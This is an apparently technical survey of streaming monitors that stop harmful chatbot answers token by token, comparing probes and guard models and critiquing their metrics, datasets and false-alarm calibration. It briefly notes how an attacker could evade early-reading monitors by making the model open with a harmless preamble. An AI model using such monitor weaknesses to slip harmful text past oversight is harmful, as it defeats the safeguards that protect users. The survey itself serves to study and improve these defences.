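Here ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and each entry of the gate g_t lies between 0 and 1. If one entry of the memory is 0.2 and the proposed value is 0.9, a gate of 0.1 gives a new value of 0.27, and a gate of 0.8 gives 0.76. During training, the gate learns to take larger values when the evidence is strong. The memory starts from a summary of the prompt. A further step moves the memory in the direction of its latest change, to anticipate rising risk, but in use this shift is only 1/2048 of that change, too small to matter much.

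Kelp needs only one label per answer. Its loss treats the first ten tokens as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. In between, one term penalizes every change in the score and another penalizes falls. For the turning answer, the loss pushes the score to be low up to token 10 and high from token 291. The two penalties don't favor a rise at token 91 over one at token 200, because a score that climbs from 0 to 1 without falling changes by the same total wherever it climbs. Kelp has to learn where the rise belongs from the differences between harmful and harmless answers. The penalty on falls also discourages a high score for the myth in the bleach answer, because the score would then have to fall by the end.

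The researchers measured the effect of the memory and the loss separately, on Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from a safety collection called WildGuard.

| Version | F1, judged by the last token | F1, any flagged token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on the latest hidden state | 0.241 | 0.498 |
| Memory added | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| New loss added | 0.667 | 0.412 |
| Both (Kelp) | 0.846 | 0.833 |

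Counting every flagged token can only add alarms, so the drop from 0.843 to 0.509 in the second row must come from false alarms. Kelp avoids nearly all of it. The new loss mattered much less on S-Eval, another collection, where the memory alone reached 0.901 and the full system 0.925.

Kelp has 20 million parameters and adds 0.42 milliseconds per token, a slowdown of about 2%. When the researchers replaced every flagged answer with a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 16.5% to 2.0%. That test discards the whole answer, so it doesn't measure what a user would have read before the flag. Because the models answered with random sampling switched off, each prompt had only one possible answer, and some of Kelp's accuracy may come from recognizing dangerous prompts.

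*TRACE* (2026) also learns from whole-answer labels but uses a score that can never fall. At each token it estimates a hazard q_i, which works like the chance that harm begins there if it hasn't begun already, and accumulates the hazards:

$$R_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

A hazard of 0.001 at every token gives a cumulative risk of 26% after 300 tokens and 95% after 3,000. Long harmless answers will therefore trigger an alarm unless their hazards stay extremely small. According to the paper, the point where R_t crosses a threshold doesn't establish where the harmful content begins.

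Other methods are meant to recover that position. *ADTGuard* (2026) uses the monitor's scores from the previous training round to turn the answer's label into graded labels for its tokens. *Run One, Get Two* adds labels at random positions and needs a labeling model only to find where the harm begins in harmful answers.

### Borrowing features from an existing guard

A single number in a hidden state rarely stands for one concept. According to a common hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has numbers and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It converts the hidden state h into a much longer list v, keeps only the k largest entries, and rebuilds the hidden state from those:

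$$v=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,v+b$$

Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible and uses no labels for harm. The entries of v, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts.

*NExT-Guard* applies an autoencoder to the hidden states of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard that judges complete texts. The idea is that such a guard must gather evidence of harm as it reads, even though it was built to give its verdict at the end. To find the useful features, the researchers take texts with a single label each and record how strongly every feature activates at its peak in each text. They then score feature j by

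$$a_j=\frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those peaks. Suppose one feature averages 3 on harmful texts and 0.5 on harmless ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5. It scores 2.5/2, or 1.25. Another averages 6 and 2 but varies more, with standard deviations of 6 and 2, and scores only 0.5. The method keeps the top 32 features. At each new token it multiplies every feature's activation by its score, adds up the products, and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. A token that activates these two features at 2 and 1 gets 1.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, or 3.

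The researchers call the method training-free and propose using public autoencoders, although they mention training one on the guard in their experiments. The method also loses the main advantage of a probe, because the service still has to run an 8-billion-parameter guard beside the chatbot. In a further experiment, features from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model, reached F1 scores of 80 to 85, so a service that already runs that model might read them directly and not need the guard. Features from an early layer scored about 20 points lower than those from the middle.

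On average, NExT-Guard beats the best earlier streaming guard in the comparison by a wide margin, but the whole margin comes from one test set.

| Test set | NExT-Guard, F1 | Qwen3Guard-Stream (4 billion), F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Average | 84.3 | 77.0 |

When SafeRLHF is excluded, the older guard is ahead by 1.6 points. None of the other guards tested scores above 63.7 on SafeRLHF, which suggests that its labels follow an unusual standard. The researchers chose NExT-Guard's features using the training portions of public safety datasets. If SafeRLHF was one of them, NExT-Guard could have learned a standard that the other guards were not trained on.

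The timing test used 300 answers in which human annotators marked every explicitly harmful token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the streaming content monitor, which were both trained on token labels, tended to raise alarms before the first marked token. The positions of NExT-Guard's alarms were distributed much like those of the first marked tokens. The researchers conclude that token-level training makes monitors react to isolated keywords.

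That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper compares only the overall distributions of positions, and these can match even when every alarm comes at the wrong point. Suppose harm began 10% of the way through half the answers and 60% of the way through the other half. A monitor that raised the alarm at 60% in the first group and 10% in the second would still produce a perfect match. The researchers also picked answers whose harmful passages were easy to locate.

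The result can be consistent with the Qwen team's own test, in which about 86% of first flags fell inside the first harmful sentence, because a flag on the first word of that sentence is on time by the Qwen team's standard but early by this one. Some early flags may also be correct forecasts, because the streaming content monitor's labels require it to predict how a sentence will end.

### Forecasting from the first token

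*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states just after an answer's first token to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. For each layer, the method trains a linear classifier to make this prediction, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights toward zero. It keeps the hidden-state values with the largest weights, enough to account for 35% of the total weight, then averages each group of values that rise and fall together across the training examples. A small neural network takes the averages from all layers as input, with more weight on the layers that predicted best in validation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduces 92,160 values to 648 and improves F1 on one test by about 5 points.

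Three language models judged every complete answer, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. ForeSight averaged an F1 of 73.1 over five test sets for Llama 3.1 8B and 76.7 for Qwen3-8B. It beat nine alternatives on four of the five sets for Llama and all five for Qwen.

The Qwen results are weaker than they look. On HarmEval, one of the five collections, only 9 of Qwen3-8B's 550 answers were unanimously judged harmful. ForeSight's accuracy of 98.9% and F1 of 83.1 (apparently macro F1) are consistent with a test set of 94 answers in which it detected the only harmful one and raised one false alarm. A classifier that called every answer in such a set harmless would have the same accuracy and an F1 of 49.7. ForeSight's scores on another collection, CatQA, are also consistent with only one correct detection of a harmful answer. These two collections account for two of ForeSight's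 three largest gains over its best rival, 26.5 points on HarmEval and 18.5 on CatQA.

Llama 3.1 8B gave many more harmful answers, so its results are better evidence. But the unanimity rule removed about a quarter of them, probably the hardest to judge. Several of the competing methods were guard models or general language models that read the first ten tokens, with instructions to choose "harmless" when the text was ambiguous. ForeSight's advantage also shrank on new data. When the researchers trained it for Llama on one collection and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 59.

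It is unclear how much of the forecast comes from the prompt. The hidden state after the first token reflects the entire prompt, so a probe could do well just by recognizing dangerous requests. To check this, the researchers applied the trained classifier to the hidden state before the first token and found lower accuracy. But the classifier was not trained on such states, so the drop doesn't isolate the token's contribution. That would have required training a second classifier on the prompt alone. Their error analysis does show that the prompt can dominate the forecast, since some false alarms followed sensitive prompts that the model answered safely or evasively.

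A first token such as "Sorry" or "Sure" can reveal a lot about what follows. But both answers about shop tags begin with "Taking", which reveals almost nothing, so ForeSight would have to give them the same score. That score could still serve as an early estimate of risk that later checks revise. Kelp can't be used this way because its training labels the first ten tokens of every answer harmless.

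### Smoothing and escalation

Anthropic has built its newer safeguards around probes. In 2025, it found that a method adding one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% overhead. Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) uses a linear probe on all layers of Claude. The probe learns from one label per exchange (the prompt and answer together), but two changes to the training make its scores usable token by token.

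The first change averages the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

Suppose harmless-looking tokens have a logit of −4 and a single token jumps to 6. The average over the window is still about −3.4, so with a threshold of 0, that token doesn't trigger an alarm. It would take seven tokens in a row at 6 to do so. Smoothing removes isolated spikes but slightly delays detection. In the researchers' tests, both shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

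The other change gives each position a weight in the loss:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{j}e^{\bar z_j}}$$

If a harmless answer has four positions, three scored −4 and one scored 2, the position scored 2 gets 99% of the weight and the loss is about 2.1. With equal weights the loss would be about 0.5, so the new loss penalizes a single confident false alarm much more. In the turning answer, the probe can score the first 60 tokens as harmless with almost no penalty under the same formula, so it learns to recognize harm more than to forecast it.

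Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The test counted an attack as stopped if the flag came at any point in the answer, so it doesn't show whether the harmful part had already appeared by then.

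Averaging the probe's logit with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The final system runs the probe on everything and calls the Haiku classifier only when the probe's score is high. The system ran in the background on real traffic for a month. The probe escalated 5.5% of that traffic, and the combined score flagged 0.05%, or about 1 in 110 escalations. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

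The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, but most of that improvement can't be due to probes. The researchers' rebuild of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and a version with two ordinary classifiers refused 0.036%. The probe's clearer benefit is that it saves computation, since the final system uses about an eighth as much as the two-classifier version.

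Google also uses probes, though so far the published work covers only prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short texts often fail on long ones. For example, if a probe averages over all tokens, the signal from a short suspicious passage nearly disappears in a long text. Thirty suspicious tokens make up 10% of a 300-token text but only 0.1% of a 30,000-token one. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens preserves the signal. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received 8% of cases, produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

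*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines whether probes can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate work on the same material, such as deploying malware versus analyzing it after an attack. It describes probes as detectors of risk that can't judge context.

### When a good score supports an alarm

Gao distinguishes three claims that a test of a probe might support. The weakest is that the hidden states contain usable information, which requires only that the probe rank new cases well. A stronger claim is that the probe improves on a competent monitor that has the same text. The strongest is that the probe's alarms are fit for use. That requires a threshold set in advance on separate data, a false-alarm rate that holds on new cases, and enough harmful cases to measure detection. It also requires deciding what counts as one case, since a user who gets ten alarms during one task has lost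 only one task.

Gao applied these standards to four tests. The ranking score is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

| What the monitor predicts | Ranking score | Caught with a 5% false-alarm limit | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt involves high stakes | 0.957 | 64% | improves on a text monitor |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | improves on a text monitor |
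| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0 of 38 cases | usable information |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no valid threshold | usable information |

The monitors in the first two rows combine hidden states with text, and those in the last two use hidden states alone.

A method with a ranking score above 0.9 can still miss every harmful case when few false alarms are allowed. For example, suppose six of 100 harmless cases receive the highest scores, followed by all 10 harmful cases. Each harmful case outranks 94 of the 100 harmless ones, so the ranking score is 0.94. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms misses all 10 harmful cases. In the agent test, the ranking score also treats each attempt separately, while the detection figure groups ten attempts at the same task.

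Thresholds can also miss their target false-alarm rates on new data. In the agent test, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% with the main monitors. In the first two tests, the thresholds were too cautious about raising alarms, producing false-alarm rates of 0.7% and 2.4% instead of 5%, which explains some of the missed detections.

The web-agent test had too few harmless cases to set any threshold. Suppose a service puts the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate above that score were 5% or more, the chance of seeing no higher score among the m cases would be at most 0.95^m. To get this below 5%, m must be at least

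$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

or 59 cases. The test had 23, which is too few even for a 10% limit, where the minimum is 29. By the same rule, the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set on WildChat takes at least 2,995 independent harmless conversations.

Gao's four tests don't show that probes fail in general, since none concerns harmful text in a streamed answer and both agent tests use a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. In the first test, adding hidden states to the text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% under the 5% limit. But the same standards apply to streaming monitors, and the F1 scores for Kelp and ForeSight don't measure what share of harmful answers either would catch under a fixed false-alarm limit. Constitutional Classifiers++ comes closer, with thresholds set on ordinary conversations and a month of real traffic, but its flag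 rate of 0.05% doesn't show how many flags were false.

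## How early harm can be detected, and whether the monitor reads the answer

The streaming content monitor stops harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, which is token 54 of a 300-token answer. If the instructions began at token 1, an alarm at token 54 detects harm that has been on the screen for 53 tokens. In the turning answer, where the harm starts at token 91, the same alarm would come 37 tokens before it. The text up to token 54 is identical to the educational answer, so the monitor would more likely be reacting to the prompt, which asks how people get security tags off, than predicting the harm from the answer, and it would stop the educational answer too.

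The counts that Li and colleagues publish for FineHarm aren't enough to tell whether an alarm 18% of the way through an answer is early or late. Harmful answers in FineHarm average 21 sentences, 46% of them harmful, and harmful words are about equally common in all parts of an answer. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first would come about 6% of the way through, and the alarm would be late. If they formed a single block at a random place, the block would start 27% of the way through on average, and the alarm would be early.

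### What the prompt gives away

FineHarm's published counts also show how far a monitor could get without reading the answer.

| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 12,677 | 6,091 |
| Harmless prompt | 160 | 10,154 |

A rule that labels an answer harmful exactly when its prompt is harmful is correct for 12,677 + 10,154 = 22,831 of the 29,082 answers, or 78.5%. It catches 98.8% of harmful answers with a delay of zero tokens, but it also stops 37.5% of harmless ones. Its macro F1 is 78.3.

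The streaming content monitor has a macro F1 of 97.5, so it must be using the answer as well. It is less clear whether the 7-billion-parameter classifier does, which was trained on complete answers but tested on prefixes. It caught 98.4% of harmful answers, stopped 36.8% of harmless ones and had a macro F1 of 78.6, almost exactly the figures for the prompt-only rule. The opening of an answer usually repeats the subject of the prompt, so a classifier that reacted only to the subject would get similar results, though the match may be a coincidence.

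In FineHarm, two-thirds of the harmful prompts have harmful answers, partly because the researchers used an uncensored model to produce more harmful answers. Ordinary chat models comply with harmful prompts far less often. In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues published a collection of 41,944 answers from seven such models, and only 3.66% are harmful. The prompt and answer labels match in 50.46% of cases.

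That is barely better than chance. About 53% of the prompts carry the label "malicious", so if prompt and answer labels were unrelated, they would still agree in 0.53 × 0.037 + 0.47 × 0.963, or about 47% of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement two sets of labels fill:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.505-0.472}{1-0.472}\approx 0.06$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

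The prompt label still helps predict whether an answer is harmful. The published totals imply that about 97% of harmful answers followed a malicious prompt, although at least 93% of answers to malicious prompts were safe. An answer to a malicious prompt was therefore at least 20 times as likely to be harmful as an answer to a benign one. A classifier can lower its training loss considerably by learning this association, even though an alarm raised for every malicious prompt would nearly always be false.

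Whether a prompt draws a harmful answer also depends on the model, and models from one family fail on some of the same prompts. For example, 43 prompts drew harmful answers from all three Gemma models and from no others.

These figures depend on labels from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which judged every answer. Two people checked 1,050 of the answers. In that sample the judge marked 163 answers as harmful, one person marked 161 and the other 103. The published agreement rates imply that the first person confirmed 138 of the judge's 163 harmful labels and the second only 94. The sample also contains a much larger share of harmful answers than the full collection, and where harm is rarer, a larger share of the judge's harmful labels is probably wrong. The gap between prompt and answer labels doesn't depend on the judge, however, since the prompt labels agreed with the two people's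 labels in only 61% and 57% of cases. Part of the gap comes from the many prompt injections labeled "malicious".

### The first third of an answer

To find out how early the answer becomes informative, Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with complete answers, then tested them on prefixes from 0% to 100% of the answer in steps of 10%. With the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve).

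Several of the classifiers had most of their final score before the answer began, so the result doesn't show that a third of the answer is nearly as informative as all of it.

| Classifier | AUPRC at 0% (prompt only) | AUPRC at 100% | Share already reached at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
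| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |

If LAYA reaches 90% of its final score after 30% of the answer, its score at that point is about 0.635. It started at 0.510, so the first 30% of the answer adds 0.125 of the 0.196 that the whole answer adds, or 64%. The answer therefore improves the score more slowly than the 90% figure suggests. The prompt may contribute even more than the table shows, because no classifier in the comparison was trained on prompts alone.

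Llama Guard is the better evidence for early detection. It performs close to chance when it sees only the prompt, but with 30% of the answer its AUPRC is about 0.78, or 88% of its final score, so the improvement must come from the text of the answer. Four of the five classifiers made most of their gain within the first 10% of the answer, which suggests that much of the signal lies in whether the model begins by refusing or complying.

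Reading the opening works when the first sentence shows whether the answer will be harmful. It would fail on the turning answer, whose first 60 tokens condemn theft. Mishra and colleagues warn that an attacker could get the model to open with a harmless preamble. Their data don't mark where the harm begins, so the results don't show whether a correct verdict at 30% came before or after it.

The percentages are also hard to use because a monitor doesn't know how long the answer will be. The researchers tested the classifiers at fixed points and didn't run a monitor that stops answers, so the false-alarm rate of repeated checks remains unknown. But they kept each classifier's alarm threshold at the value chosen for complete answers, and a threshold chosen for short prefixes might give better precision and recall on those prefixes.

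### A guard that judged the prompt

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, directly tested whether a monitor was reading the answer, and found that the first version of their guard mostly did not read it. They work at Astroware AI, which builds guard models, so they have a commercial interest in the product, but they also describe several failed attempts. The guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters, reads the prompt and then gives each token of the answer a probability p_t that the text so far is unsafe.

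The monitor's training labels mark the onset of harm, defined as the first character of the passage that makes the answer harmful. Tokens before the onset are labeled 0 and later ones 1. For the first training set, a judge model quoted the harmful passage and a program located the quote in the answer. If two judges disagreed, the researchers excluded the answer from the loss.

The loss gives extra weight to tokens near the onset, because those tokens decide when the guard raises the alarm. With ℓ for the error on one token and w_t for that token's weight,

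$$L=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y_t,p_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

In the first round of training, tokens within 16 positions of the onset of harm had a weight of 5, and the rest had a weight of 1. In the answer that turns harmful partway through, the 33 tokens from 75 to 107 would carry 38% of the total weight, instead of 11% with equal weights. Answers that are harmful from the first token have no transition from harmless to harmful text, so all their tokens count equally.

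The stopping rule has two parts:

$$\text{stop at the first } t \text{ for which}\quad p_t\ge 0.975\quad\text{or}\quad \min(p_{t-1},p_t)\ge 0.70$$

The rule stops an answer after one very high score, such as 0.98, or two high scores in a row, such as 0.75 and 0.8. Scores of 0.75, 0.4 and 0.8 let the answer continue because the high scores aren't consecutive. The two-score condition has the same form as the two-token rule in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The single-score condition is meant for very short harmful answers. A rule that needs a long run of high scores can't stop an answer of one to three tokens, and standard tests contain so few of these answers that the weakness hardly affects F1.

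The first version was trained on 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were harmful. Only 3,122 of the harmful answers (2.2%) opened with harmless text, because models that comply with harmful requests usually start giving the instructions immediately. The extra weight around the onset of harm therefore almost never applied.

To test what the guard had learned, the researchers built 332 matched pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one that turns harmful partway and one that stays harmless, like the turning and educational answers about shop tags. The guard handles a pair correctly if it raises an alarm only on the harmful answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

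| Alarm on | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful answer only | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 134 | 40.4% |
| The harmless answer only | 0 | 0% |

The guard flagged 60% of the harmful answers and 46% of the harmless ones. If its alarms within a pair had been independent, it would have flagged both answers in 27% of pairs and only the harmless one in 19%. It actually flagged both in 46% of pairs and never flagged only the harmless one, so its alarms depended heavily on something the two answers share.

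The guard gave the two answers different verdicts in 46 pairs, all in the right direction. It was therefore reading the answers, though they seldom changed its verdict. Lenin and colleagues argue that it must be judging the prompt, because a guard that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards and this one never did. This argument is weak, because a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either. The two answers in a pair also share a subject and probably much of their vocabulary, so the test can't prove that the prompt alone was responsible when both got the same verdict.

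The timing of the alarms is stronger evidence. In harmful answers, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset of harm, but the guard also stopped 46% of the harmless twins, too many for the early alarms to show excellent foresight. The limit on false alarms derived earlier for V, the probability of eventual harm, is much lower. When half the answers are harmful, a monitor that knew V for this mix and stopped when it reached 0.9 would stop at most 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of the harmless ones.

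A later, intermediate version still had the problem. On public test sets, 37.4% of its false alarms came within the first three tokens. Its average score at the first token was 0.59 on the harmless answers it went on to flag and 0.24 on the harmless answers it didn't flag. The text of a single token is unlikely to explain that difference.

The guard can't have relied on the prompt alone, though. At least 45% of the training answers to harmful prompts were harmless, so a guard that judged only the prompt would have made many errors in training. But nearly all the harmful answers were harmful from their first token. The prompt and the first few words were therefore usually enough to predict the label, and the guard gained little by learning to read further. This would also explain the 134 pairs with no alarm, if their harmless openings kept the score low. Similarly, an earlier model in the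 same series could miss a harmful answer that opened with one sentence of refusal.

### Teaching the guard to read further

The researchers collected the guard's errors and generated 106,043 new answers aimed at correcting them. Half of these answers are harmful, and 51.2% of the harmful ones begin harmlessly. Every harmless answer has a harmful counterpart that responds to the same prompt with similar length and vocabulary. For answers that turn harmful, the researchers generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they know exactly where the harm begins.

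They adopted the rules about twins after two failures. In the first, they relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding any harmful counterparts. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the guard had begun to treat whole subjects as safe. In the second, the twins came from different language models. The share of pairs handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The guard could have told the twins apart by their writing style, so a high matched-pair score is good evidence only if the two answers differ only in whether they are harmful.

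Better twins didn't solve every problem. In an early round, the original guard had an average F1 of 72.8 on the public tests, compared with 69.1 for a guard given further training on the corrective answers and 70.7 for one trained from scratch on the old and new data together. The further training corrected many errors but also moved the scores closer together, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless answers as well as before.

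Averaging each parameter of the original guard with the matching parameter of the corrected guard worked. The released guard, made this way, has an average F1 of 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. F1 rose most on XSTest-Response (from 68.0 to 85.4) and WildGuardTest (from 58.9 to 71.9), where most answers are harmless replies to prompts that sound dangerous. We would expect this improvement if the guard now relied less on the prompt.

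The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers chose the stopping rule's two thresholds on the same test sets. This made little difference, since F1 was 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on half of each set and tested on the other half. But that check doesn't address the corrective data, which were partly based on the guard's errors on those six test sets. The researchers excluded the test answers and near-copies of them, but the guard may still have learned the sets' particular standards.

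The released guard beats the best streaming version of Qwen3Guard by 2.6 points on average, but by only 0.4 points without the SafeRLHF test set. SafeRLHF also accounted for the whole advantage of *NExT-Guard*.

Averaging also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, the averaged guard had a recall of 47.6% on answers that turn harmful partway, against 72.6% for the corrected guard alone. The averaged guard had the higher F1 on the public tests, 81.0 against 76.3, so selecting by F1 favored the guard that missed over half of the answers that turn harmful partway. Lenin and colleagues say that a service more concerned with catching harm early may prefer a mix closer to the corrected guard. They report no matched-pair score for the released version, and the 88% comes from the early attempt with mismatched twins.

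Across the six test sets, the released guard misses 19.5% of harmful answers and stops 14.3% of harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, the correction cut the false-alarm rate from 14.1% to 4.9% but raised the miss rate from 28.7% to 30.1%. A separate version for 17 languages learned mainly from data with one label per answer, so most of its harmful training answers count as harmful from the first token. This encourages the same shortcut, though many of its prompts come with several answers, which should help.

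### Counting the delay from the onset

Monitors with similar detection rates can differ in how soon they detect harm after it begins. When allowed to stop at most 5% of harmless answers, ToRA, the monitor in *Run One, Get Two*, caught 83.6% of the 813 marked answers, with a median delay of 5 tokens from the start of the harmful passage. A pilot version trained without onset labels caught 85.0%, but its median delay was 25 tokens. The pilot was a single training run, but a fivefold difference in delay is probably too large to be noise.

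Even this measure provides little evidence about foresight here, because Kavumba and colleagues count only about 73 of the 813 answers as opening with a harmless sentence.

The onset of harm may also mean different things in different datasets. In the first HaloGuard training set, 97.8% of harmful answers are harmful from the first token. *Kelp* reports that the first harmful word falls within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of its samples. The answers themselves may differ, but so do the definitions of onset. If an answer begins "Here is a simple way to get the tag off at home", a judge looking for the harmful passage may mark the first word, while one looking for the first harmful word may mark "tag" or something later. Delays measured from the onset are comparable only when the onsets were marked by the same method.

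*SingProbe Technical Report* introduced SingStreamBench, a test with more answers that turn harmful late. It has 210 answers checked by hand, and a larger version has 2,428. Some answers refuse harmful requests, and a monitor that reacts to the prompt would flag them. Others start with harmless text from an answer that later turned harmful, but continue safely. In the answers that turn harmful late, the model gives background information or a disclaimer before the harmful content, or answers harmless questions before a harmful one.

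A monitor can identify harmful answers very well but locate the harm within them less well. The team's reproduction of Kelp ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one 99.4% of the time, the best result in the comparison. But it ranked a harmful token above a harmless one only 90.9% of the time, while the team's own monitor did so 96.0% of the time.

Late-turning answers and matched pairs work best together, because an alarm before the onset is ambiguous by itself. That applies to the early alarms of the two trained guards in *NExT-Guard*, which could be forecasts or reactions to the subject. The three explanations predict different results:

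| Test | Monitor reacts to the prompt | Monitor recognizes harm | Monitor foresees harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful from the start | alarm at once, or never | alarm at once | alarm at once |
| Answer that turns harmful late | alarm long before the onset, or never | alarm soon after the onset | alarm before the onset, once the text points to harm |
| Harmless twin of that answer | same verdict as for the harmful one | no alarm | few alarms |

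The first row, which describes most existing test answers, hardly distinguishes the monitors at all.

*SingProbe Technical Report* also tested more directly whether the monitor can predict harm before it appears. The researchers took 500 prompts, each with the harmless opening of an answer, recorded the monitor's score at the end of each opening, and sampled eight continuations of each. Among the openings with the lowest scores, about 2% of continuations turned harmful, compared with 43% among those with the highest. If the labels are right, the openings contained no harm for the monitor to detect. But it could have been reacting to the prompt, because the 500 cases mix dangerous requests with innocent ones, and a monitor that scored only the request would produce a similar pattern. The same doubt applies to ForeSight's predictions from the first token.

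A second experiment came closer to holding the prompt fixed. It used 16 openings that had each led to three to five harmful continuations out of eight. The researchers extended each opening with 24 passages of 64 tokens, scored the results, and sampled eight continuations of each. About 76% of the continuations were harmful. Discarding the half of the passages with the highest scores lowered the share to 53%, about as low as it could have gone if the researchers had chosen which half to discard after seeing the outcomes.

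The 76% is odd because V is a martingale, so extending an opening at random shouldn't change its average risk, which was estimated at between 38% and 63% from the first eight continuations. Requiring the 24 passages to be different may have overrepresented unusual ones. More importantly, many passages may already have contained harmful text after 64 tokens, so the experiment doesn't separate predicting harm from recognizing it. A test of prediction alone would have to compare different openings of answers to the same prompt and score each one while its text is still harmless.

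## Controlling false alarms when every token is checked

A monitor that checks every token of a 500-token answer has 500 chances to stop it by mistake. Suppose each check raises a false alarm 1% of the time and false alarms are independent. The monitor would then stop 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, of harmless answers.

Real mistakes cluster, because consecutive checks read almost the same text. If the 500 checks were worth only 20 independent ones, the monitor would stop 18% of harmless answers, but nobody knows that number in advance. Gao notes that a false-alarm rate of p per check leaves the rate over n checks almost completely open:

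$$p\ \le\ \text{false-alarm rate}\ \le\ \min(1,\,np)$$

If each of 500 checks has a 1% false alarm rate, the share of answers with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the same answers raise a false alarm at every check, and 100% if the false alarms are spread widely enough that every answer gets at least one.

A provider that wants false alarms on at most 5% of responses could divide that target by the number of checks, allowing 0.01% per check if there are 500. This keeps the total within 5% however the mistakes depend on each other, but when they cluster, the monitor flags far too rarely and misses harm it could have caught. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, met the same problem with models that get stuck repeating themselves. Their comparison monitor, which flagged tokens at random, could flag only about one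 token in 10,000 if it was to disturb at most 5% of normal responses.

### The highest score in each answer

Counting false alarms per answer works better than counting them per check. A monitor with a fixed threshold stops an answer if and only if the answer's highest score exceeds that threshold. The provider can therefore collect a calibration set of complete, harmless answers that were not used in training, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. Each answer contributes a single score, so the dependence between its tokens no longer matters.

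The same idea covers other stopping rules. Suppose a harmless answer has four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3. If one high score is enough to stop it, the answer contributes its highest score, 0.7. If stopping requires two high scores anywhere in the answer, it contributes the second-highest score, 0.3. If the two must be consecutive, it contributes 0.2, the highest level that two neighboring tokens both reach.

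The calibration answers should be as long as those in live use. A longer answer has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold set on short answers would stop too many long ones. In De Negri and colleagues' tests, every probe also flagged a larger share of tokens in normal responses as the responses got longer.

*StopLoss* (2026), a monitor for agents, also sets its threshold using the highest score from each successful run, because it ends a run the first time a score crosses the threshold.

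### Conformal risk control

If 5% of the calibration answers exceed a threshold, the rate on new answers may still be higher, because the provider chose the threshold to fit those particular answers. Conformal risk control corrects for this. It extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. Write R̂(λ) for the share of the n calibration answers that a threshold λ would stop, and α for the target false-alarm rate. The method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

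$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha$$

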